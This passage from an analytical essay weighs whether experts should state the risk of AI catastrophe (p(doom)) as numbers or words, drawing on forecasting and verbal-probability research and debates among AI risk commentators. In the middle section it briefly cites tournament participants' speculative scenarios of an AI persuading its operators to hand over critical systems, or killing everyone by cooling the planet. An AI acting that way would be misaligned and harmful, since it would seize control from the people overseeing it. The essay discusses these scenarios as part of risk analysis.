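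The results at the ends of the scale are the most relevant to AI catastrophe, and they depend on the forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts of 0 to 14% to the middle of that range, Brier scores became 86% worse on average for superforecasters and 3% worse on average for ordinary forecasters. Ordinary forecasters' median Brier score improved slightly, and their average and median log scores both improved. Friedman told the museum that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events, but the published figures clearly support this only for superforecasters.

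The superforecasters who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38% have at least shown, on short-range questions, that their low probabilities carry information. An AI researcher who says 0.1% but has never tested his forecasts could be more like the ordinary volunteers, whose extreme forecasts were often too extreme, so rounding his figure up might even make it more accurate. Rounding also loses nothing if a number contains no information, and some experts doubt that numbers for AI catastrophe contain any.

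We can learn little about probabilities below 1%, even from the superforecasters' results. The finest scale Friedman and colleagues discuss has steps of one percentage point. For the log score, they changed every forecast of 0% to 1%, because the score gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast of something that happens. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data. A study like this can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

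The loss would also be hard to detect with Brier scores. If readers replaced the superforecasters' 0.38% with 3%, the midpoint of ODNI's lowest grade, they would overstate the risk eightfold, but the expected Brier penalty would be only 0.0007. So the small losses on seven-grade scales are no evidence that such scales are good enough for catastrophic risks.

### Choices made from words and from numbers

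A less accurate probability doesn't always lead to a worse choice. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to gamble on odds given in words or in numbers. Budescu and Wallsten review these experiments, including several of their own, in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995).

In the first, which they published with Weinberg in 1988, they found out which number and which phrase each person thought best described each of 11 spinners. They then used these descriptions as the odds in lotteries, which some people bid for and others rated for attractiveness. People won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less when they saw numbers, but their bids and ratings were almost identical in both formats.

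That was an easy test for words, because people were reading descriptions they had chosen themselves. In 1990 Budescu and Wallsten used pairs instead. One person, the forecaster, saw the spinner and described the odds to another, who bid without seeing it. The bidders generally took a phrase to mean something closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. The average bids and expected winnings were still the same with words as with numbers, but the variance of the bids was 2.44 times as high with words.

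In a study closer to real life (Erev and Cohen, 1990), four expert sportscasters forecast basketball games in both words and numbers, and 36 students used the forecasts to rank gambles. The researchers disguised the events so that the students had to rely on the experts. The students could expect to earn about the same with either format.

Budescu and Wallsten think people turn a phrase into a single number when they have to act, and that this number varies from one occasion to the next but is about right on average. Someone making many small bets can tolerate that variation, because a bid that is too high on one gamble may make up for one that is too low on another. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system may get only one chance, so the extra variance from using a phrase matters more than being about right on average. The spinner experiments also used probabilities large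 enough to see as a slice of a disc, whereas the slice for a 0.1% risk would be too thin to see.

In an experiment by Tsao and Wallsten (1994), people estimated from a forecaster's description how often an event would occur in 100 tries. Words and numbers worked equally well when there were two possible outcomes, but estimates from words were less accurate when there were four. In related experiments, people thought "even chance" best fitted 50% when there were two outcomes and 25% when there were four. The future of AI has more than two possible outcomes, so a reader who hears "an even chance of catastrophe" may not know which outcomes catastrophe is being compared with.

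The format can also change what people pay attention to. González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten (1994) had people rank gambles in which bigger prizes came with lower odds. People tended to prefer the gambles with better odds when the odds were given in numbers, and the ones with bigger prizes when the odds were given in words. They therefore earned more with words when the big-prize gambles were the better bets, and more with numbers when the gambles with good odds were. On average, they did equally well with either format. If people treat risks in the same way, "a serious possibility of extinction" would make them think mainly about extinction, while "a 0.1% chance of extinction" would make them think more about how small the chance is.

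Vague words can benefit a group. In a 1991 experiment by Erev, Wallsten and Neal, one member of a group, the forecaster, described the odds of three events, and three others each chose an event to bet on. When the group earned most if its members bet on different events, forecasters increasingly used words instead of numbers as the rounds went on. They seem to have noticed that vague descriptions led people to make different bets. Vagueness could therefore be useful in AI safety research when the goal is for researchers to try different approaches, but it would be harmful for governments that need to agree on a common rule.

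### How numbers affect caution and confidence

Intelligence officials have often worried that numbers make readers overconfident and too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received them as words.

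But when the professionals judged probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones.

Earlier research on this is mixed. In the 1980s the German psychologist Zimmer argued that people should judge uncertainty better in words than in numbers, because they had talked about it long before probability theory appeared in the 17th century. He had 90 soldiers answer 150 questions about political science and describe in words how sure they were. They appeared less overconfident than people usually are with numbers. But he seems to have offered them only about five phrases, and he didn't compare them directly with people who gave numbers.

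Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) ran a more careful version. They asked 21 people to judge 600 statements about geography, demography and history, using words in some sessions and numbers in others. To compare the two formats, they also measured which probabilities each person thought each phrase covered. The answers were very similar, but people were somewhat more overconfident when using words, the opposite of what Zimmer had reported. People also answered "50%" more often than they chose "toss-up" or its equivalent. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that some people use 50% to avoid committing themselves, since they can defend it whatever happens. If so, the numerical answers may understate people's overconfidence.

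The 2017 experiments are more relevant to AI risk because they tested professionals on policy questions rather than volunteers on general knowledge. The results give an expert who is bad at estimating a good reason to be wary of stating a number, but they don't suggest that using a word would improve the underlying judgement. Training may reduce the problem. In the Good Judgment Project, one hour of training improved people's forecasts, and the benefit lasted.

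Zimmer also suggested that people think more about qualitative evidence when they expect to answer in words, and more about figures when they expect to answer in numbers. Budescu and Wallsten found the idea intriguing but thought it needed further tests. Such an effect could matter for judging the risk of AI catastrophe, where much of the evidence consists of arguments and incidents. A researcher who has to give a percentage might lean too heavily on the few figures available, such as other people's p(doom). Interviewers could guard against this by asking for the reasons before the number.

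## Why some experts refuse to give a number, and the replies

Experts who won't put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe usually know that words are vaguer. They think a number does more harm than the vagueness, either because listeners will assume it rests on evidence that nobody has, or because they will treat it as an answer even though it leaves out most of what matters. Many also have firm views on what governments should do about AI, and it is harder to hold those views without assuming some number for the risk.

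### Numbers with no method behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on guesses about the risk, though not to people making such guesses in private or as an academic exercise. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they suggest that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would want to see the evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because most probabilities people come across, such as an insurer's, rest on some method. A guess therefore looks better founded when it is given as a percentage than when it is given as a phrase.

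Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Comparing a driver with a different set of drivers may change the insurer's estimate by 20%, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

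Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

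The last way to justify a number is to trust a forecaster's judgement because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction, and they argue that track records can't expose someone who exaggerates very rare dangers. They also read the reasons participants gave in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might talk its operators into handing over critical systems, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

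They conclude that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather drop the numbers. They praise the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction for being blunt, although they strongly disagree with it.

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the companies and users who lose out are entitled to a reason they can examine, and a forecaster's belief that the risk is 10% isn't one. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasts may be too high, such as that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They deliberately leave out reasons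 why forecasts may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want the restrictions.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case, based on whether evidence can show that a probability is wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they turned six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. The only comparably direct test of a p(doom) of 30% is whether the catastrophe happens, and either outcome is consistent with 30%. The essay also draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. On this view, someone who states a p(doom) is presenting uncertainty as if it were risk.

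A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. She said that they call the risk "negligible", which is a probability phrase, and that they claim restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question "by how much?" The first example is a little unfair, because they wrote only that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible. The second is a real difficulty for them, and one reader of their essay wondered how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can forecast the risk itself.

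She also argued that numbers show how people's views respond to events. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then someone uses AI for a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had thought such an attack 1% likely, so he raises his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worried person had thought it 80% likely, so he raises his only to 10.2%.

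The sceptic's figures don't fit together. If an attack has a 1% chance, and extinction has a chance of one in a thousand after an attack, then the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is already ten times his original estimate for extinction by any route. She presumably didn't intend this, but it supports her case, since nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had called the risk "remote" before the attack and "somewhat less remote" after it.

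Some people go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and say that a probability for a one-off event has no meaning. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that everyone finds it meaningful to say "Humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050". Anyone who accepts "probably" for a unique event has accepted that its likelihood comes in degrees, and it is hard to see why writing the degree as a number should make it meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, but they object that the figures for AI are unreliable and that nobody has justified them to the public.

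Much of that complaint remains valid despite the replies, but it applies to words as well. A government that banned open models because of "a serious possibility" of catastrophe would owe the people hurt by the ban an explanation just as much as one that cited 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, and forecasters can do that while also giving a number.

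### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky, the researcher who helped make p(doom) popular, has argued against made-up probabilities since at least 2008. In *When (Not to) Use Probabilities* he wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers," meaning that people usually shouldn't turn a gut feeling into a probability unless they have counted or calculated something. He thinks the laws of probability govern all good reasoning, but that people often can't do the calculation and reason worse when they pretend to. For example, a fielder can run to catch a ball without knowing where it will land, and would probably drop it if he stopped to assign a probability to each possible spot.

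His main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers to show that it could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes replied that the papers might contain an error. The speaker put the chance of an error at one in 1,000 or more, and gave the same odds that the collider would destroy the world if there was one. The combined chance is at least one in a million, or at least 8,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

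Yudkowsky didn't dispute that the papers might be wrong, but he objected to the two figures. The speaker had no method for producing them and, he suspected, would have produced them no matter what the physicists had written. He proposed instead debating a general rule that would ban physics experiments whenever we can't be absolutely certain of the arguments for their safety. People who discuss the rule are more likely to remember earlier experiments and to notice what else it would forbid.

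He admitted that this left him with a contradiction. He would be much more alarmed by a machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as confidently as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He preferred to live with the inconsistency until he knew which belief to change. He also granted that putting feelings into numbers can help people notice such inconsistencies, as it had for him.

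Several of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed at the time. One argued that it is better to make up the two component figures and multiply them than to make up the final answer, because nobody can multiply by instinct. Another pointed to a joke in the essay, where Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't be sure the speaker would have used the same numbers regardless, "but it has a probability of 75%". This reader found the figure useful even though it was a gut feeling offered in jest, because without it he would have thought Yudkowsky was more certain.

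Yudkowsky explained that he writes "maybe", "probably" and "surely" because writing "40%", "70%" and "95%" would look silly. With that explanation he came close to publishing a word scale. His 70% for "probably" matches the most frequent answer from Wark's policy officers, but few readers of his other essays would guess that by "maybe" he means less than even odds.

He later objected to p(doom) in particular, in a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. He wants to know the probability of doom given some course of action, which the figure omits, and he notes that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how the world works. He also says that most people who give a number have never had the calibration training that would make it meaningful. He doesn't force his own intuitions into numbers because doing so may damage them. He says people at parties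 use the number as a sort of astrological sign, and he would rather ask them for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

The person who posted the thread agreed that people fixate on p(doom), but disagreed that they should use words instead. He suggested that most people should give a range as wide as their uncertainty, such as "somewhere between X and Y%". He thought this better than "probably not" or "very unlikely" because people mean different things by those phrases and need common units. The experiments on printed ranges described earlier support him. His proposal also answers the worry about false precision, since a person who says "between 2 and 40%" isn't claiming to be precise.

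It doesn't answer the worry about damaged intuitions. One commenter said he had often seen Yudkowsky make that claim but had never read a longer defence of it. There is little evidence on either side. Zimmer suggested that people think more about qualitative evidence when they expect to answer in words. If true, this would support Yudkowsky, but nobody has tested it properly.

Yudkowsky's replacement question was also hard to answer. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, since a United Nations treaty and an American regulation differ greatly, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the chance of extinction to 10%, to 1% or to zero. Settling that second point soon requires a probability. Another commenter, who works on preventing AI takeover, said it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing it. He added that he mostly uses estimates that assume particular facts about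 AI and particular precautions, so he and Yudkowsky agree about which numbers are most useful.

The same post quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies how AI systems work internally. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined because he was not particularly confident in his answer. He added that the habit of asking people for a quick figure makes such figures seem more important than they are. This is a modest and fairly good reason for refusing. It doesn't commit him to saying that nobody could estimate the risk, and listeners learn that he has an answer of some kind.

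Refusing doesn't stop other people from supplying the number. Cosmos Institute lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as roughly 95 to 100%.

### What the figure leaves out

The objection that p(doom) doesn't specify an event would hold even if there were a good way to estimate it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that people use the term for the chance that AI kills us within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after someone builds superintelligence, assuming that someone does. A commenter on his essay invented a conversation to show how this causes confusion. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control of their future. Bob puts the chance of that at 95%, but he uses "doom" only for killing, so he says 5%. Alice concludes that Bob isn't worried about losing control. They actually disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable,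 but they never get to discuss it.

An AI safety researcher made the same complaint at greater length in a 2026 essay that calls p(doom) a dumb meme. He has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity and still put their p(doom) at about zero, because a few thousand people would survive. He doesn't mind statements like "I'm worried about AI", because everyone can tell they are vague and will ask what the speaker means. But "40%" sounds clear, so two people can mean different things by it without noticing.

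He also explained how exchanging numbers can distort an average. Suppose two people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first writes down 1,000. The second, an expert, would have written 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000. The expert may have improved his own guess, but the average is now 2,000 instead of the 3,000 that independent guesses would have given, because the first guess has counted twice. People who adjust their p(doom) towards Hinton's and then appear beside him in a survey distort its average in the same way. He would rather ask what evidence has changed someone's mind and by how much. A very gloomy person might have moved from odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction to odds of 9 to 1. That person would still sound desperate, but a listener would want to know what evidence had cut the odds to an eleventh of what they were.

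His last complaint is that p(doom) makes people sound like spectators of something they can influence. If he told his wife that he saw an 8% chance of divorce within five years, she might take it as a sign of weak commitment and raise her own estimate to 14%, and their estimates might keep rising until they divorced. When the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that he doesn't intend to slow down either. Some people have a low p(doom) because they assume that humanity will see the danger and act carefully, but listeners may take the low number to mean that such care is unnecessary. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* also objected that the term makes the risk sound like something nobody can change, such as the Planck constant in physics.

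It isn't obvious how to remove human action from an estimate of AI risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids and climate change. Scientists can estimate how often a large asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect it, and roughly how much the planet would warm if nobody tried to cut emissions. But AI poses no risk without human activity, because people build it. Nor can improving the technology be cleanly separated from working on safety, because companies have to make AI do what users want in order to sell it. Two people who each say 10% may therefore be assuming different amounts of effort on safety.

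Several people gave an easy reply to part of this, which is to define the event and the period when asking the question. That works in conversation, but Hubinger defined both and newspapers still changed his deadline. On fatalism, one commenter replied that the best and worst things he could personally do would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, so it hardly matters whether his p(doom) takes his own choices into account. This is a good answer for most individuals, but not for the president of the United States, the head of a large AI company, or the public as a whole, whose choices add up. They need to know how the risk would differ between policies, which a single figure doesn't show.

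A speaker can give a number without sounding fatalistic. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *p(doom)*, told an audience that she had put the overall probability of doom at 19% that morning. She warned them not to take the figure too seriously, because she might change it the next day. She then explained that several inputs to her calculation depended on what people did. For instance, more research into what goes on inside AI systems would change the chance that we can't make them do what we want.

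The host of Doom Debates, a show that asks every guest for a p(doom), defended the question on different grounds. He granted that arguing about 30% versus 70% would waste time if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside that range or dispute the idea of giving one. He thought the answer provided only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no to an evenly balanced question, but that this bit was important. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. The host thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy.

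The example is persuasive, although it doesn't quite fit his description. Tegmark and Ball both fall outside the range of 10 to 90%, so a question that sorted people only into "inside" and "outside" would have put them together and missed the useful information, which is the end each is at. Their views on policy may also have come first and shaped their numbers. Even so, a viewer who heard the two figures would know within seconds that the debaters disagreed about the size of the danger and not only about the merits of regulation. "I take the risk seriously" and "I think the risk is small" would have conveyed this less clearly, and would not have shown that the estimates differed at least 900-fold.

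*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes a similar use. Its author asks people who work at AI companies for their number. If it is below 1%, he assumes they haven't heard the arguments and explains them. If it is 80%, he skips the arguments and talks about what someone in their position should do. He concedes that p(doom) is of little use when both people know the subject, and that they should discuss their reasons instead. He is also rather quick to assume that anyone below 1% hasn't heard the arguments, given that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament was below 1% after spending months on them.

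King recommends naming the exact event when talking to people who know probability. With everyone else, he recommends plain sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He argues that explicit probabilities strike most people as strange, and that putting a strange claim in a strange format makes both easier to dismiss. He points out that campaigners persuaded the world to take nuclear war and climate change seriously without leading with percentages. A commenter objected that such sentences invite the answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and said he knew no way to answer this without probabilities. King replied that the other person has then brought up probability, so the speaker can use it without having led with it.

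### Misread percentages

Readers can also misjudge what a number implies. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. They argue from this case that numbers fail to convey even roughly how concerned someone is, because people without much quantitative training sort very large and very small probabilities into categories such as "insignificantly small".

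Khan's remark shows that a percentage doesn't tell people how worried to be. But her listeners discovered the misunderstanding only because she gave the figure. If she had said only that she was optimistic about AI, they would have assumed she thought the danger was tiny, much as Kent's colleagues had assumed they agreed on what "serious possibility" meant. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They needed a number to explain how far their view was from Khan's.

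Their case is stronger when they point to how widely the estimates vary. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together AI experts and superforecasters for several months and paid them to persuade one another. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, quoted earlier, comes from this tournament. The table gives the estimated probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

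| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

Among the AI experts, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower quartile. The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds despite the money. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

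These figures are four years old and predate most of today's systems. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, the median was 10% and the quartiles were 1% and 25%. That median is about triple the earlier one, but this doesn't show that experts raised their estimates, because the later survey asked different people and covered extreme disempowerment as well as extinction. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower fell from 48 to 25, but this may only reflect the broader question.

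Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the spread of estimates that policymakers shouldn't take any of the numbers too seriously. That may be right, but policymakers know about the spread only because the participants gave numbers. If most of the same people had answered "unlikely" instead, an official might have concluded that they agreed.

In Erev and Cohen's sportscaster experiment, mentioned earlier, as in other studies, people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Many people presumably hold both preferences, depending on whether they are speaking or listening. An expert who finds "very low" a more natural way to describe a risk would probably still want a figure from his own surgeon. The finding weakens the claim that experts avoid numbers for the audience's benefit, although it comes from people discussing sport and doesn't prove that listeners use numbers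 well, as Khan's case shows.

### Whether refusing avoids a number

An expert who refuses to give a probability often still says what should happen. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe whose loss is L. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the measure. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Taking the measure costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking when

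C + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(rL).

If the measure costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $100 trillion loss, then C/(rL) is 10 billion divided by 50 trillion, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Among people who accept these inputs, those who support the measure are treating the risk as higher than that, and those who oppose it because they think the danger is too small are treating the risk as lower, even if they never name a probability.

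The threshold changes with the cost. This table keeps r at one half and L at $100 trillion, and compares the two medians from the tournament with the threshold.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold for p | AI experts' median, 3% | Superforecasters' median, 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% | worth taking | worth taking |
| $1 trillion | 2% | worth taking | not worth taking |
| $10 trillion | 20% | not worth taking | not worth taking |

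The eightfold disagreement between the medians matters only for the middle measure. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who was working on how to estimate p(doom), proposed in an email and a comment that appear with Marcus's essay to work out first the thresholds at which a decision changes, and only then ask for probabilities. If a government would do the same thing at any probability from 10% to 90%, a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't help it decide.

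The calculation rests on several assumptions, and a critic can reject any of them. One is that people can put a price on the catastrophe. A loss of $100 trillion is only $12,500 for each person alive, which is very little for human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives counts for $10 million, the threshold for the $10 billion measure falls from one in 5,000 to one in 4 million. Another assumption is that r is known. If the measure removes only 1% of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises to 1%. The calculation also treats a certain cost and an equal expected loss as equally bad, and it leaves out side effects and better uses for the money. An expert can therefore oppose the measure without thinking the risk is small, for example because he thinks the measure wouldn't work. But then he should give that as his reason, because his real objection isn't that nobody can know the probability.

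Very large values of L cause a different problem. Some people include in L all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes the threshold practically zero. A risk described only as "not zero" would then justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They are right that a made-up probability is dangerous in such a calculation, but a phrase is no safer if the person using it has already decided that any risk above zero is enough to justify the expense.

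Their own recommendations mostly don't depend on the value of p. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible. For such a policy, C is zero or less, so it is worth having at any p. They also oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. If so, r is negative, and no value of p could justify a restriction with C above zero. But their opposition relies on a judgement about the effect of restrictions, and there is no more of a track record for that than for p. If that judgement is wrong, they would need some idea of p to decide whether such a restriction was worthwhile.

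Cosmos Institute replies to the demand for a number by describing how institutions already manage without one. They fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap steps that they can reverse, set limits on observable harms and ask for results before they spend more. It gives the example of governments, which prepare for pandemics without "a big round number" for the chance of the next one. These habits are sensible, and a cheap, reversible step can be justified even if p is low, so people who disagree widely about p can still agree to take it. But somebody has to decide which dangers deserve even cheap steps, and Britain makes that decision in its risk assessment with a numerical cut-off of roughly 1 in 100,000 a year.

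Marcus thinks the lack of an estimate is no excuse for doing nothing. He writes that people who dismiss AI risk because nobody can calculate it are confusing what we can know with what can happen: "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us." He also thinks we should take precautions against a catastrophe caused by engineered organisms, even though nobody can say precisely how likely one is.

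He is right, but his argument doesn't show how much precaution to take. It would apply equally to the alien landing that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined, and nobody wants to spend billions on that. Marcus avoids that conclusion by judging how large the risks are, even without numbers. He is not very worried about extinction and considers a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity much more likely. He also writes that the probabilities are not high enough to justify bombing data centres, an extreme step that he associates with Yudkowsky. This sets an upper limit on the risk without stating a figure. Hassabis also declines to give a number, but he asks for perhaps ten times more research, which makes sense only if the risk is above some minimum.

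If an expert refuses to give a number, an interviewer could therefore ask whether he would spend $10 billion of public money to halve the risk, and whether he would spend $1 trillion. An expert who can't choose between 5% and 15% could say yes to both on the assumptions in the table, and the audience would learn that he puts the risk above 2%.

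## Who can be held to account for a word or a number

People can hold an expert to account for a statement of risk by scoring it against what happens, asking for the reasons behind it, or catching the expert in a contradiction or an unexplained change of mind. Numbers are much better than undefined words for scoring and for catching contradictions. Neither words nor numbers force an expert to give good reasons, and scoring doesn't work for forecasts of extinction.

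### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

The Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor compared words with numbers from the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus had asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. She compared their combined forecast on three dates with what President Biden and the press were saying at the time. The last column gives each forecast's Brier score, given that Russia invaded.

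| Date | In words | Metaculus | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | Foreign Policy: Moscow "probably won't move" | 34% | 0.44 |
| 28 January | Biden: a "distinct possibility" | 45% | 0.30 |
| 9–11 February | Al Jazeera: Russia "will not invade" | 70% | 0.09 |

Biden's phrase can't be given a single score because people disagree about what it means. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites surveys by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which people read "distinct possibility" as anything from 21% to 84%. The lowest reading would score 0.62, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, and the highest would score 0.03, which is excellent. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, used the same phrase on the eve of the invasion, so listeners couldn't tell from the words whether the White House had grown more worried. In 1964, Kent had told analysts to avoid this phrase.

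The comparison makes Metaculus look slightly better than it was. Its first two forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have, and most people would call 34% "probably not", so in December its users roughly agreed with Foreign Policy's headline. She also chose the example after the invasion. If Russia had not invaded, the 70% forecast would have scored 0.49 and Al Jazeera would have looked right.

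One outcome isn't enough to tell which of the three numbers was right for its date. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* gives the example of a forecast that a law had a 25% chance of surviving in court. The law survived, and the journalist David Leonhardt declared the forecast wrong, though events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Metaculus's numbers are useful for accountability because anyone can combine them with its forecasts on other questions and calculate an average.

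Abbot Smith of the CIA tried to calculate such an average for National Intelligence Estimates, and gave up. Smith (1969) reckoned in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* that the estimates issued since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgements. Most were so easy that a good average would mean as little as a major-league baseball team's record against amateurs. Many others were impossible to check, for example because they predicted how foreign governments would respond to US actions that never happened.

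The wording also made the estimates hard to grade. If analysts called an event possible and it happened, Smith would have to mark them correct, even though a great many things are possible. If they wrote "probably" and it didn't happen, he couldn't decide whether they were 60% wrong, completely wrong, or even right, because the government might have read the estimate and prevented the event. On 18 August 1953 analysts wrote that the Soviet Union might test a thermonuclear weapon at any time, but it had already tested one that month. Smith thought the agencies' record on this weapon was good or bad depending on how one looked at it.

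According to Smith, when an estimate said something would "probably" happen and it didn't, senior officials treated the estimate as 100% wrong. In September 1962 an estimate discussed at length whether the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, without stating that they probably wouldn't. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had ruled the missiles out "without reservation". Smith admitted that the tone had given that impression. He thought the drafters had meant that the missiles were unlikely but the danger was serious enough to prepare for, which is much the same as what many people would say about AI. A percentage would have separated the likelihood of the missiles from the seriousness of the danger, and Kennedy would have found it harder to misremember.

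In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) said that commentators have good reason to be vague. He said they leave out the conditions, the period and the likelihood because they know the world will surprise them and want to keep their followers' trust when it does. Kent had suspected his own colleagues of something similar. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments prevent this by requiring people to give a probability for a well-defined outcome by a set date. Words can also be scored, but only if they have defined ranges, so that a scorer can use the midpoint of each published range, as Friedman and colleagues did.

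### Forecasts that no survivor can mark wrong

If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, so a forecaster can guarantee the best score by giving extinction a probability of zero, whatever they believe. Suppose someone gives it a probability of q. Anyone alive to calculate the Brier score will enter 0 for the outcome, so the score will always be q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is zero.

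Huang's forecast of 0% by 2030 will therefore get a perfect Brier score of 0 in any future where someone calculates it, while a forecast of 10% will get 0.01. Forecasters normally get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but here they get it by saying zero, whatever they believe.

Survival still provides some evidence. It slightly favours a forecast of 0% over one of 10%, because the first gave humanity a 100% chance of surviving and the second gave it 90%. It would count heavily against a forecast of 99.99%, but Yampolskiy set no deadline for his. Forecasts of lesser catastrophes can be scored even if the catastrophe happens, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to check who had predicted it.

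### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trusting people who have forecast other rare events well can't work either. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event anyone asks them about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event.

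Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

These huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". One of them may get easier questions or luckier outcomes, which makes G's small error almost impossible to detect. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give the same answer, and get the same score, whenever the true probability was 1% or more. Their scores would differ only on rarer events, and luck would matter much less.

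The following calculation is this report's, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Let ε be the lowest probability G will give, here 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event rarer than that. With the Brier score, F's expected lead on the event is (ε − p)², the penalty for a wrong probability from the earlier section. Averaged over p from 0 to ε, this is ε²/3.

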